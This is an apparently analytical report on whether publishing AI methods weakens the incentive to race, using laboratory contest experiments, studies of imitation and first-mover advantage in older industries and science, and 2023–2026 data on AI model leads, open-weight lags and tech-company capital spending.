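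Students entered 41 percent of the winner-take-all contests and 62 percent of the shared-prize contests. The gap was widest when they knew that one opponent was exceptionally good. In that case, 7 percent entered the winner-take-all contest and 51 percent entered the shared-prize contest. Against weaker opponents, more than 90 percent entered under either rule.

Sharing the prize did not make contestants work less hard. When Cason and colleagues required another 24 students to compete under both rules, the students averaged 13.4 correct answers in the winner-take-all contest and 13.6 in the shared one. But contestants had little opportunity to slow down in five minutes of arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about companies that could spread a project over extra months.

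The clearest effect was that a shared prize drew in weaker competitors, and in theory newcomers can intensify a race. But Boudreau and Lakhani's open contest attracted fewer entrants than the secret one. One likely reason is that it paid only the top five and the people they credited, so an average programmer could still expect to win nothing. More than 40 people looked at others' code and never submitted any, and Boudreau and Lakhani think some may have given up after seeing it. Whether open AI methods attract newcomers may similarly depend on whether a company in tenth place can make money.

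In a later experiment, students chose how much to spend, which gave them more room to hold back. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had 144 students play 60 rounds each, against a randomly chosen opponent each round. Both students received 100 tokens per round and could spend some on effort to win a prize of another 100. An effort of *e* cost *e*²/100 tokens. The computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number to get a performance score.

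Each student played under three rules. Under the first, the student with the better performance won the whole prize. The second was a lottery, in which a student with 60 percent of the pair's total performance had a 60 percent chance of winning the whole prize. Under the third, that student received 60 of the 100 tokens. Luck mattered more in half the sessions, where the random number ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0.5 to 1.5.

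The table compares the students' average spending, calculated from their payoffs, with the Nash equilibrium. At that level of spending, neither student could expect to gain by spending more or less.

| Prize rule | Predicted, less luck | Actual, less luck | Predicted, more luck | Actual, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance takes all | 50.0 | 43.3 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Lottery for the whole prize | 12.0 | 30.3 | 9.7 | 24.2 |
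| Prize split by performance | 12.0 | 22.9 | 9.7 | 21.1 |

Sharing the prize reduced spending, but by much less than theory predicted. In the sessions with less luck, students spent 47 percent less when they split the prize than when the better performer took it all. Theory predicted a 76 percent drop. In the sessions with more luck, spending fell by 28 percent instead of the predicted 61 percent.

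The table also has evidence on the other way openness might calm a race, which is to make effort less decisive without changing the prize. When extra luck made effort less decisive in the contest where the better performance took the whole prize, students spent about a third less, compared with the fall of half that theory predicted.

Students in the lottery spent about two and a half times the predicted amount. According to Cason and colleagues, almost all experiments on winner-take-all contests find such overspending. Overspending is less common when contestants share the prize. Several earlier experiments found spending close to the prediction in shared-prize contests, but they did not add luck to performance.

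Part of the explanation is that people like to win. When Cason and colleagues offered a prize of zero, 58 percent of the students still paid to compete. The 15 students who put in the most effort for the zero prize also put in about nine points more effort than the others, on a scale of 0 to 100, in each of the contests for money. If executives or officials feel the same way, a smaller financial prize would weaken only part of their motive to race.

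In the sessions with less luck, students spent 24 percent less under the split than in the lottery. In the others, they spent 13 percent less. Theory predicts equal spending, because an extra unit of effort earns the same amount on average in both. Supporters of openness could welcome this result, since dividing an all-or-nothing prize may calm competitors somewhat even if their average returns to effort do not change.

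### Research that leaks to a rival

In these laboratory contests, nobody benefited from a rival's work. In *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets*, by contrast, Suetens studied pairs of participants acting as competing firms, where each firm's research partly or fully benefited the other. When the benefit was full and the participants could communicate, they settled on the amount of research that was best for the two firms together. Otherwise, their choices moved toward the Nash equilibrium.

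In the earlier example based on d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, complete spillovers halved equilibrium research to 1.0 unit per firm. If the firms instead maximize their joint profit, complete spillovers raise research per firm from about 0.9 units to 2.8, because neither firm leaves the work to the other. AI companies that published their research and coordinated might also speed up, unless they coordinated because they feared an accident.

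Cooperation on research may also weaken competition for customers. In another experiment, *Does R&D Cooperation Facilitate Price Collusion?*, Suetens let some pairs sign binding research contracts. These pairs charged higher prices in the rounds when they had a contract, whether spillovers were absent or complete. If AI companies behaved this way, leaders that shared research might keep more of their profits than we would expect given the spread of their methods.

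### Position in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the winner always received 100 units, and both players always saw each other's progress and previous choices. Because the experiment varied neither the prize nor disclosure, it is useful here only for asking whether people respond to their position in a race as well as to the payoffs.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long. Unsafe steps also paid more right away, but they raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. For a winner who had always chosen the unsafe step, that chance was 60 percent in one group and 90 percent in another. The two groups chose unsafe steps equally often, despite the large difference in expected payoffs. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent,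 chose them at a different rate, but the paper's figure caption and regression estimates conflict on whether that rate was higher or lower.

The evidence on how a player's position affects their choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen the safe step in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose the unsafe step next. This result was barely statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen the unsafe step against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned this analysis when they designed the experiment. The evidence that players copied their rivals was more consistent. The odds of an unsafe choice were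 roughly twice as high after the opponent had made one.

### From small games to firms and states

With random assignment, researchers can tell whether a rule change caused a change in behavior, which they can rarely do with real companies. If Boudreau and Lakhani's programmers had worked just as hard with open code, the argument for openness would have looked much weaker. But the size of such an effect probably does not carry over to an AI company, because the programmers competed for only a few hundred dollars, and the students in the 2020 contest experiment earned about $24.50 each for 90 minutes.

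Overspending may be easier for students than for companies, because the students received a fresh 100 tokens every round, however badly the last one had gone. A company that repeatedly spent two and a half times what its prospects justified would have to keep finding investors willing to fund it. A government that feared military defeat might be less constrained, but none of these experiments had stakes of that kind.

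Openness was also unusually dependable in the programming contest, because the platform published every submission immediately and everyone in the open group knew it would. An AI company has to guess whether its rivals will still be publishing in two years, so it has less reason to relax than the programmers did.

Short games also leave little time for a head start to become a lasting advantage. Programmers could not use an early lead to sign up customers or buy more chips, and every algorithm had to run on an ordinary computer. The contest therefore could not test the objection that the winner of an AI race keeps its advantage after its methods become public.

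## Evidence from other industries and from science

Older industries provide a more direct test than the experiments of whether winning is worth less once methods spread. Inventors in those industries, unlike participants in the experiments, had a chance to turn a head start into a lasting business, often while rivals were copying their work.

### Who profits when an invention is easy to copy

Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, asks why companies that invent something important often earn little from it. His explanation starts with how easily rivals can copy the invention. Coca-Cola can sell its syrup and keep the formula secret, but the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method used in planning, is almost impossible to protect. Teece thinks strong protection is rare. A published AI training method has about as little protection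 as the simplex algorithm.

When copying is easy, profits depend on who controls the complementary assets. Some are generic, such as the ordinary equipment used to make running shoes. Many factories own it, so none can demand much of the profit from a new shoe. Other assets are specialized, such as a sales force that hospitals trust or a network of trained repair staff. They are slow to build, and hard to rent because whoever builds them risks a large loss if the product fails. If rivals can copy an invention that needs specialized assets, the owners of those assets have an advantage over the inventor. Teece argues that a company with a complete monopoly over them could conceivably take all the profits.

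His main example is the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray images into cross-sections of the body. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was so sophisticated that hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing, which EMI was slow to recognize. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had reputations for good service. They could also take EMI's scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric was taking orders by 1976. Technicare overtook EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover. Besides copying, a new federal rule on hospital spending contributed to the collapse by sharply reducing the market in 1977.

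MITS introduced the first personal computer but had disappeared from the business by the end of 1984. By then IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of its personal computers, though neither their design nor their parts were advanced when it launched them in 1981.

In both cases the prize was still large, but the inventor did not get it. This fits the idea that openness can make a race less intense by making speed less decisive, even if the winner still earns far more than the losers. A company that owns the necessary assets can let others go first and then copy them, while a company without those assets has less to gain by hurrying. But Teece advises inventors who face easy imitation to secure scarce assets before their rivals do. If AI companies followed that advice, publication would shift some of their competition from research to assets such as computing power.

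The stage of an industry also affects whether the first mover wins. Early on, companies try very different designs, and complementary assets such as large factories and distribution networks matter little. A follower can then win by improving on the inventor's design. De Havilland's Comet jet entered airline service about six years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland could not recover in time to adopt the better design. Once the market settles on one design, companies compete more on price, and complementary assets become important.

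Teece chose his cases to illustrate a theory, so we can't use them to estimate how often inventors lose. The longer list in Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel's *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* has the same limitation, because it includes only companies that failed to profit from their innovations. Among them are the early search engines that lost to Google and the social networks Friendster and MySpace, which lost to Facebook.

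### How companies protect their returns

Surveys cover a wider range of companies. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 American industries to rate how well different methods protect the competitive advantage of an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). In the table, "learning curve" means the advantage a company gains as it gets better at making something.

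| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

For products, the executives rated sales and service highest and secrecy lowest. That supports the critics of the openness argument, because a company that publishes its methods gives up secrecy but keeps its sales force. Publishing puts lead time more at risk, since a company may be ahead only because its rivals don't know how it did something.

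Levin and colleagues' data suggest that a company that publishes an AI training recipe may lose some of its lead time along with its secrecy. A training recipe is a process, and in their answers about processes, executives who rated secrecy highly also tended to rate lead time and the learning curve highly. Publishing seems less likely to weaken a company's advantage in sales and service. In the answers about products, executives who rated sales and service highly also tended to rate lead time and the learning curve highly, but their sales and service ratings were not strongly linked to their ratings for secrecy.

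Secrecy looked more important in a later survey. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) analyzed 1994 responses from 1,478 American industrial research labs. The labs reported that lead time effectively protected 53 percent of their product innovations, secrecy 51 percent, complementary manufacturing 46 percent, complementary sales and service 43 percent, and patents 35 percent. For processes, secrecy ranked first at 51 percent, compared with 38 percent for lead time. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change in secrecy's rank doesn't prove that companies had become more secretive. But by these figures, a company that published everything would lose its second most effective protection for products and its most effective one for processes.

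Both surveys measure opinion. Levin and colleagues also left out companies without publicly traded securities, so their sample includes few start-ups, which often lack a sales network.

In *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, Cohen and Walsh (2000) used the 1994 survey to study how leaks affect research spending. They compared 54 industries by how effectively companies could protect innovations and how often information from rivals had suggested new research projects. Industries with better protection spent more on research relative to sales, but only the result for patents and other legal protection was robust. When they held protection constant, industries where companies got more ideas from rivals also spent more.

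Publishing AI methods might therefore both reduce research spending, by weakening protection, and increase it, by giving rivals more to work with, as the race models also suggest. Any increase might come from companies finding more projects worth paying for rather than from racing harder.

Cohen and Walsh found little sign that protection was weaker where more information flowed between rivals, although they had expected it to be. Lead time and complementary assets seemed to protect innovations about as well in industries with large flows as in those with small ones. The main exception was secrecy, which was less effective where companies learned about rivals' research from new employees. Overall, the results are weak evidence against the premise that spreading methods makes winning worth less. With only 54 industries, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed, and the measure of information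 flow counted useful tips from rivals, which reveal much less than a complete recipe.

### From knowing to copying

Technical information leaks quickly even when companies try to keep it secret. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American companies and found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Publication can therefore save rivals only limited time, since many would have the information a year later anyway.

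A rival that knows how something works still has to build it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. These figures include factories and marketing as well as research. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that patents did not reveal.

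Suppose a product took three years to develop, and a rival starts work only when it learns how the product operates, a year after launch. If imitation takes 70 percent as long as the original development, which is the average, the rival needs another 2.1 years, so the innovator has the market to itself for 3.1 years. If the innovator publishes everything at launch, the rival can start a year earlier, and the lead falls by about a third. Detailed instructions would also shorten the 2.1 years, by an amount that depends on how much work the rival still has to do after reading them.

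The executives Levin and colleagues surveyed gave similar estimates. In 89 of 129 industries, they typically said a competitor would need one to three years to duplicate a major new unpatented product. In another 25 industries, they typically said a year or less. Duplicating such a product usually cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development. Executives in a few industries, including guided missiles, reported very high copying costs with or without a patent, presumably because the products were complex.

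The executives rated their own independent research the best way to learn about a rival's technology, at an average of 5.0 for products on the seven-point scale. Taking the rival's product apart scored 4.8, and publications and technical meetings scored 4.1, about the same as hiring the rival's researchers. The rating for publications covers only what companies chose to publish, which was probably not their most valuable knowledge. The ratings still suggest that a company needs capable researchers of its own to use what others reveal.

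Published science seems to spread faster than technology. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas took to spread between companies. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. Science is easier to use than technology in some ways and harder in others, so publication may not explain the whole difference. Both lags are also longer than the time it took to learn the idea, because a company cites an idea only after it has done and written up its own work.

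Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years of launch, yet companies kept innovating. Mansfield concludes that they did so mainly because they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years. An AI company with the same expectation could publish its methods and still have a strong reason to be first.

### When arriving first pays

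In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) give much the same reasons for a lasting lead as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield do: switching costs, reputation and early control of scarce resources, such as mineral deposits or shelf space. Lieberman and Montgomery also list technical leadership, which a company can keep by learning from experience or holding patents.

Followers, however, can avoid much of the cost of research and of teaching customers what a product is for, and they can wait until it is clear which design people want. An early leader may also be slow to respond when technology or tastes change, especially if it has invested heavily in the old way of doing things. First movers therefore tend to do well where the early resources are scarce and remain useful, while followers tend to do well where the pioneer's investments soon become obsolete. EMI was first, but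 its patents and early sales were not enough because it had not secured the assets that mattered.

*The Right Game* (Brandenburger and Nalebuff, 1995) describes how the first mover in aspartame, a sweetener sold as NutraSweet, kept its position. After the European patent expired in 1987, the Holland Sweetener Company began making a competing version. It hoped to win Coca-Cola and Pepsi as customers when the American patent expired in 1992, but shortly before then both companies signed new long-term contracts with Monsanto, NutraSweet's owner. Monsanto had years of manufacturing experience and a brand that customers recognized, and neither cola company wanted to be the one that had dropped the brand.

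Coca-Cola and Pepsi used the prospect of a second supplier to get much lower prices from Monsanto, which remained the leader but earned less. Someone who looked only at market shares would have concluded that the freedom to copy made no difference, even though it had reduced the prize. The same could happen in AI if a leading company kept its customers but had to charge them less because rivals knew its methods. Market share alone is therefore a poor measure of how openness affects the prize gap.

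Early and late entrants are also hard to compare because they may differ in more than timing. Lieberman and Montgomery returned to the subject in 1998 and connected the timing of entry to the resources that companies already had. A company with strong research may enter early, while one with strong marketing can wait. If the early company does well, the reason may be its research ability rather than a first-mover advantage, and it might have done equally well if it had entered a year later.

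### Separating spillovers from lost business

A rival's research can help a company by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. A simple comparison of companies mixes the two effects. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by using the fact that companies with similar technology don't always sell to the same customers. IBM and Intel, for example, patented in many of the same fields but sold mostly different products.

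The three economists measured how close each pair of companies was in technology, from the overlap in their patents, and how close they were in the market, from the overlap in their sales. For each company they then calculated two totals:

technology pool = sum over other companies of (technological closeness × research stock)

rivalry pool = sum over other companies of (market closeness × research stock)

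A company's research stock is its accumulated research spending, with older spending discounted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A has a technological closeness of 0.8 to company B and a market closeness of 0.1. If B adds $100 million to its research stock, A's technology pool grows by $80 million and its rivalry pool by $10 million. If company C sells the same things as A but uses different technology, C's research mostly enlarges A's rivalry pool.

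Bloom and his coauthors studied American companies from 1981 to 2001 and found that those with a larger technology pool had more patents, higher productivity and a higher stock-market value. Companies with a larger rivalry pool had a lower market value, but the pool had no clear effect on patents or productivity, as we would expect if rivals were taking customers without changing how well the company worked. To check whether research spending was the cause, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects.

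The benefit from spillovers was larger overall than the harm from losing business to competitors. The economists estimated that the return on research was about 55 percent for society and 21 percent for the company that paid for it. Most of the value therefore went to others, yet companies still did the research, and a rival's research still reduced their market value.

The average also includes many companies that benefited from someone else's research but were in other markets and had no reason to race against it. Leading AI developers are close to one another in both technology and customers, so each one's research both helps and threatens the others. The finding that the benefits are larger across the whole economy does not establish that they are larger between two such companies.

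### Science, where researchers publish and still race

Academic science is the hardest case for the argument that openness reduces the incentive to race. Researchers publish their results for anyone to use, so the winner of a race keeps no monopoly on the knowledge. Yet they still compete intensely for priority, the credit for being first.

Hill and Stein (2025) measured the value of that credit in *Scooped!*, a study of structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps each structure confidential until the related paper appears. Hill and Stein looked for teams that had independently deposited the same structure before either result was public. The losing team had therefore finished or nearly finished its work when it learned that someone else had published first.

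Scooped teams still received much of the credit. They were only about 2.5 percent less likely to publish than the winners, but 18 percent less likely to get into one of the top ten journals, and their papers received about 20 percent fewer citations. Hill and Stein estimate that the loser received about 45 percent of the pair's combined citations, compared with zero in a winner-take-all race. Much of the difference in citations came from the journals that published the papers, so editors and reviewers had a large part in deciding how much a team gained by being first.

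Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists and found that they overestimated the harm of being scooped. People choose their pace according to what they expect to lose, so knowing that the gap in rewards between first and second place is small may matter as much as the gap being small. Similarly, publishing AI research could reduce the real advantage of winning but have little effect on developers' behavior if executives still believed that the winner would take everything.

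The estimate probably understates how much some teams lose. A group that hears of a rival's result may abandon its own project halfway through, and abandoned projects never reach the archive. Citations are also only part of the reward, since a few prominent papers can determine who gets a job.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein asked whether competition affects how scientists work. In their model, a researcher can improve a result by spending longer on it, but risks losing priority. The most scientifically promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that researchers will rush them. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's promise from information available before anyone had solved its structure. They compared the quality of the structures using the archive's objective measures of how well each one fits the experimental data.

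The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and researchers finished their structures faster but at lower quality. Important proteins might simply be harder to work with, so Hill and Stein also examined structures from research groups with less need to publish first. In these groups, promise was less strongly related to both haste and low quality. This supports the idea that the race for credit caused much of the rushing. The scientists gave up careful work to save time, which closely parallels the fear that AI developers will skimp on safety.

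A reward for being first can survive full disclosure. The first team to publish a protein structure keeps its priority even though anyone can then use the structure. Scientists also claim priority by publishing, so requiring publication would not reduce the reward and might make it easier to establish who was first.

Unlike the labs in Gan's model, however, the teams in these races generally kept their structures confidential until they were ready to publish. Their behavior is therefore better evidence about AI labs that publish completed work than about labs that would share each step.

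### How far the record applies to AI

The strongest lesson for AI is that companies that can copy a method do not always take the inventor's profits. EMI lost its business because other companies had the assets that hospitals needed. Monsanto kept its customers after other companies gained the right to copy its product, although it had to lower its prices. Which outcome is more likely in AI depends on who owns the complementary assets, such as computing power, customers and data. A large developer that has plenty of these as well as the best methods is in a stronger position than EMI was, while a small laboratory that publishes a breakthrough is in a weaker one.

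Estimates of how long copying takes are harder to apply to AI. Manufacturers often needed new factories and supply chains, while software developers can run published code as soon as they have suitable machines. The estimate of one to three years to duplicate a major product may be too long for AI when the method is public, though an expensive training run can still exclude most imitators.

Science may be a better guide to the motives of AI researchers than to those of their employers. Researchers can want to be known for a discovery even if publishing it destroys its value as a trade secret, and companies can seek similar prestige to attract staff and investors. But most companies also need revenue, which a rival can take from them even if it can't take credit for their earlier discovery.

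None of these industries had a prize comparable to military dominance, and a faulty scanner or protein structure could not cause a worldwide disaster. The record is therefore most useful for understanding commercial competition between developers.

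## How long AI leads last, and whether spending fell when methods spread

Executives in older industries typically expected a rival to need one to three years to duplicate a major new product. Leading AI developers now have a lead of a few months, even though most of them kept their methods secret. The largest technology companies plan to spend almost three times as much on data centers and other capital projects in 2026 as they did in 2024. Both facts count against reading the shorter lead as a sign that the prize for being first is shrinking, as supporters of openness might.

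### How often first place changes

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI, rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one score. Epoch AI rates a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In July 2026, Epoch reported how many days each record-setting model stayed in first place before a higher-scoring one came out. OpenAI's GPT-4 lasted 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. The seventeen models that followed it through June 2026 lasted a median of about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting among them, OpenAI's o1, led for 98 days.

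The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took this turnover as a sign of much fiercer competition. But companies change places less often than models do. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, eight of the 17 changes after GPT-4 were OpenAI replacing its own model. The release dates in that list give the following sequence:

| Company in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 |
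| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | – |

OpenAI was in first place for 596 of the 635 days between September 12, 2024, and June 9, 2026. The seven-week median lead depends on how companies schedule releases. A company that spreads a year's progress over six models will have six short leads even if no rival comes close.

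The time one company takes to catch up with another is a better test, and Epoch's list allows a rough estimate of it. Another company passed o1's score after 104 days, GPT-5's after 103, GPT-5.2 Pro's after 126 and GPT-5.5 Pro's after 47. Small differences in score can change these figures a lot. No other company passed OpenAI's o3 for 216 days, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after 84. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring only 0.3 points higher, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

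OpenAI had not published the training recipes for any of these models. Rivals still caught up within months, so publishing the recipes could have shortened OpenAI's lead by a few months at most.

A lead of a few months can be worth a lot in a large market. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion, or more than $21 billion every four months. A short lead can also push companies to hurry. In its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI suggests that companies will find it hard to keep a market advantage if their models' capabilities stay fixed, so they face pressure to keep building better ones. The reward for each model may shrink while companies lose more by pausing, as Bostrom feared.

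### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight model sets a limit on how long a closed model offers something unique. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. They calculated the lag in three steps:

1. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they found the highest-scoring open-weight model released so far.
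2. They looked for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. To test this, they repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the samples.
3. They counted the days since that date, then averaged the results for the whole period.

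The 5 percent rule favors open-weight models. On April 20, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored between GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had come out 153 days earlier, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If the difference between Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro was not statistically significant, the lag would be counted from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro at the earliest, making it 130 days or less. Edwards and Emberson's average lag rises from four months to six if an open-weight model must score higher to count as having caught up.

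They also found an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the leaders need about seven months to gain 8 points. The lag is probably closer to six months than four, even before allowing for problems with the benchmarks.

Other researchers have used different tests. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team that runs a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills. The most recent estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far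 Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Comparison | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| WeirdML team, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| WeirdML team, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
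| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests or let some of the test questions into the training data. Scores then rise faster than the model's usefulness. The WeirdML team expects the lag on real work to be even longer than on private benchmarks, because large closed labs get more feedback from business customers, though it calls this speculation. Closed labs also don't release some of their best models, and Epoch's index compares only models with enough public results.

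Other errors can exaggerate the lead of closed models. People who test open-weight models on private questions often run them through outside hosting services, which can introduce faults that lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark, which may have made closed models look further ahead. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, criticizes CAISI and Epoch for testing programming with a simple setup instead of the tools that developers train their models to use.

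Open models' lag behind closed ones has not steadily shrunk. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, compared with four months for early 2026.

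### Four ways to catch up

These lags reflect everything that helps a follower catch up, including its own discoveries. Knowledge passes between developers by at least four routes, and only one of them, published papers, depends on the leader disclosing its methods.

When a lab releases a model's weights, rivals can use the model without training it themselves, but they do not learn what data went into it or which experiments failed. An employee who moves to a rival can bring that kind of knowledge.

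The fourth route is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, which requires only access to the rival's product. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many people attribute Chinese labs' fastest progress to distillation, although several of the labs deny it. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. If much of that catching up came from distillation, American labs could not have prevented it by withholding papers, and publishing more would have made less difference to the prize than supporters of openness hope.

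In late 2026, Western developers made distillation harder. Anthropic strengthened its defenses in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. A longer lag would suggest that distillation had mattered, but the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so researchers could not attribute the change to either cause alone. Nor is it certain yet that the lag will grow. In November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that open models had narrowed the gap again, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

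### What DeepSeek disclosed in January 2025

R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is the best-known case of a developer publishing a valuable method that others had kept secret. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first such models on September 12, 2024, without explaining how it trained them. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, on January 20, 2025. On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139.7, between OpenAI's early o1-preview (135.8) and the full o1 (142.7).

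DeepSeek released R1's weights for anyone to use, including commercially, and published a paper on its training. DeepSeek had started with V3, a model it released in December 2024, and trained it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. With this technique alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6 percent of problems on the AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, to solving 71 percent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples at the start and about 800,000 more before a final round of training. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which could save rivals some trial and error.

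DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code, but others could quickly reproduce the basic idea. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed a similar effect in a small model that learned a number game, for about $30. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the missing data and code.

Matching DeepSeek's results at a larger scale was harder. In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a basic version of DeepSeek's algorithm scored only 30 percent on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 percent with the same starting model. The team reached 50 percent after adding its own techniques, which it published with its code and data. So DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and a capable team needed about two months to make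 up for them.

Alibaba released Qwen3, an open-weight model, on April 28, 2025, 98 days after DeepSeek released R1. Qwen3 came within 0.1 points of R1 on Epoch's index, though one can't tell from the release dates how much Alibaba learned from DeepSeek.

Investors reacted as if R1 threatened the demand for chips. On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Some investors reasoned that the large technology companies might not need such large data centers if developers could build good models with less computing power.

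### What the large companies then spent

Before R1 appeared, Microsoft had announced a budget of about $80 billion for the year to June 2025. Four days after R1's release, but before Nvidia's shares fell, Meta announced a budget of $60 to $65 billion for 2025. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced their plans in early February, when R1 was already well known in the industry. Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025, compared with about $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion. In July, Alphabet raised its figure to $85 billion.

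The four companies' combined spending has kept growing. Charles Fitzgerald, a commentator who follows their budgets, reported in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024. Those figures imply a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026.

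| Period | Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | – |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | +64% |
| 2026 (company forecasts in October) | $720–740 billion | +76% to +80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion | +84% |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same forecast range. In January, the companies planned to spend about $640 billion. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so the October forecasts imply that fourth-quarter spending will be about the same as in the third quarter.

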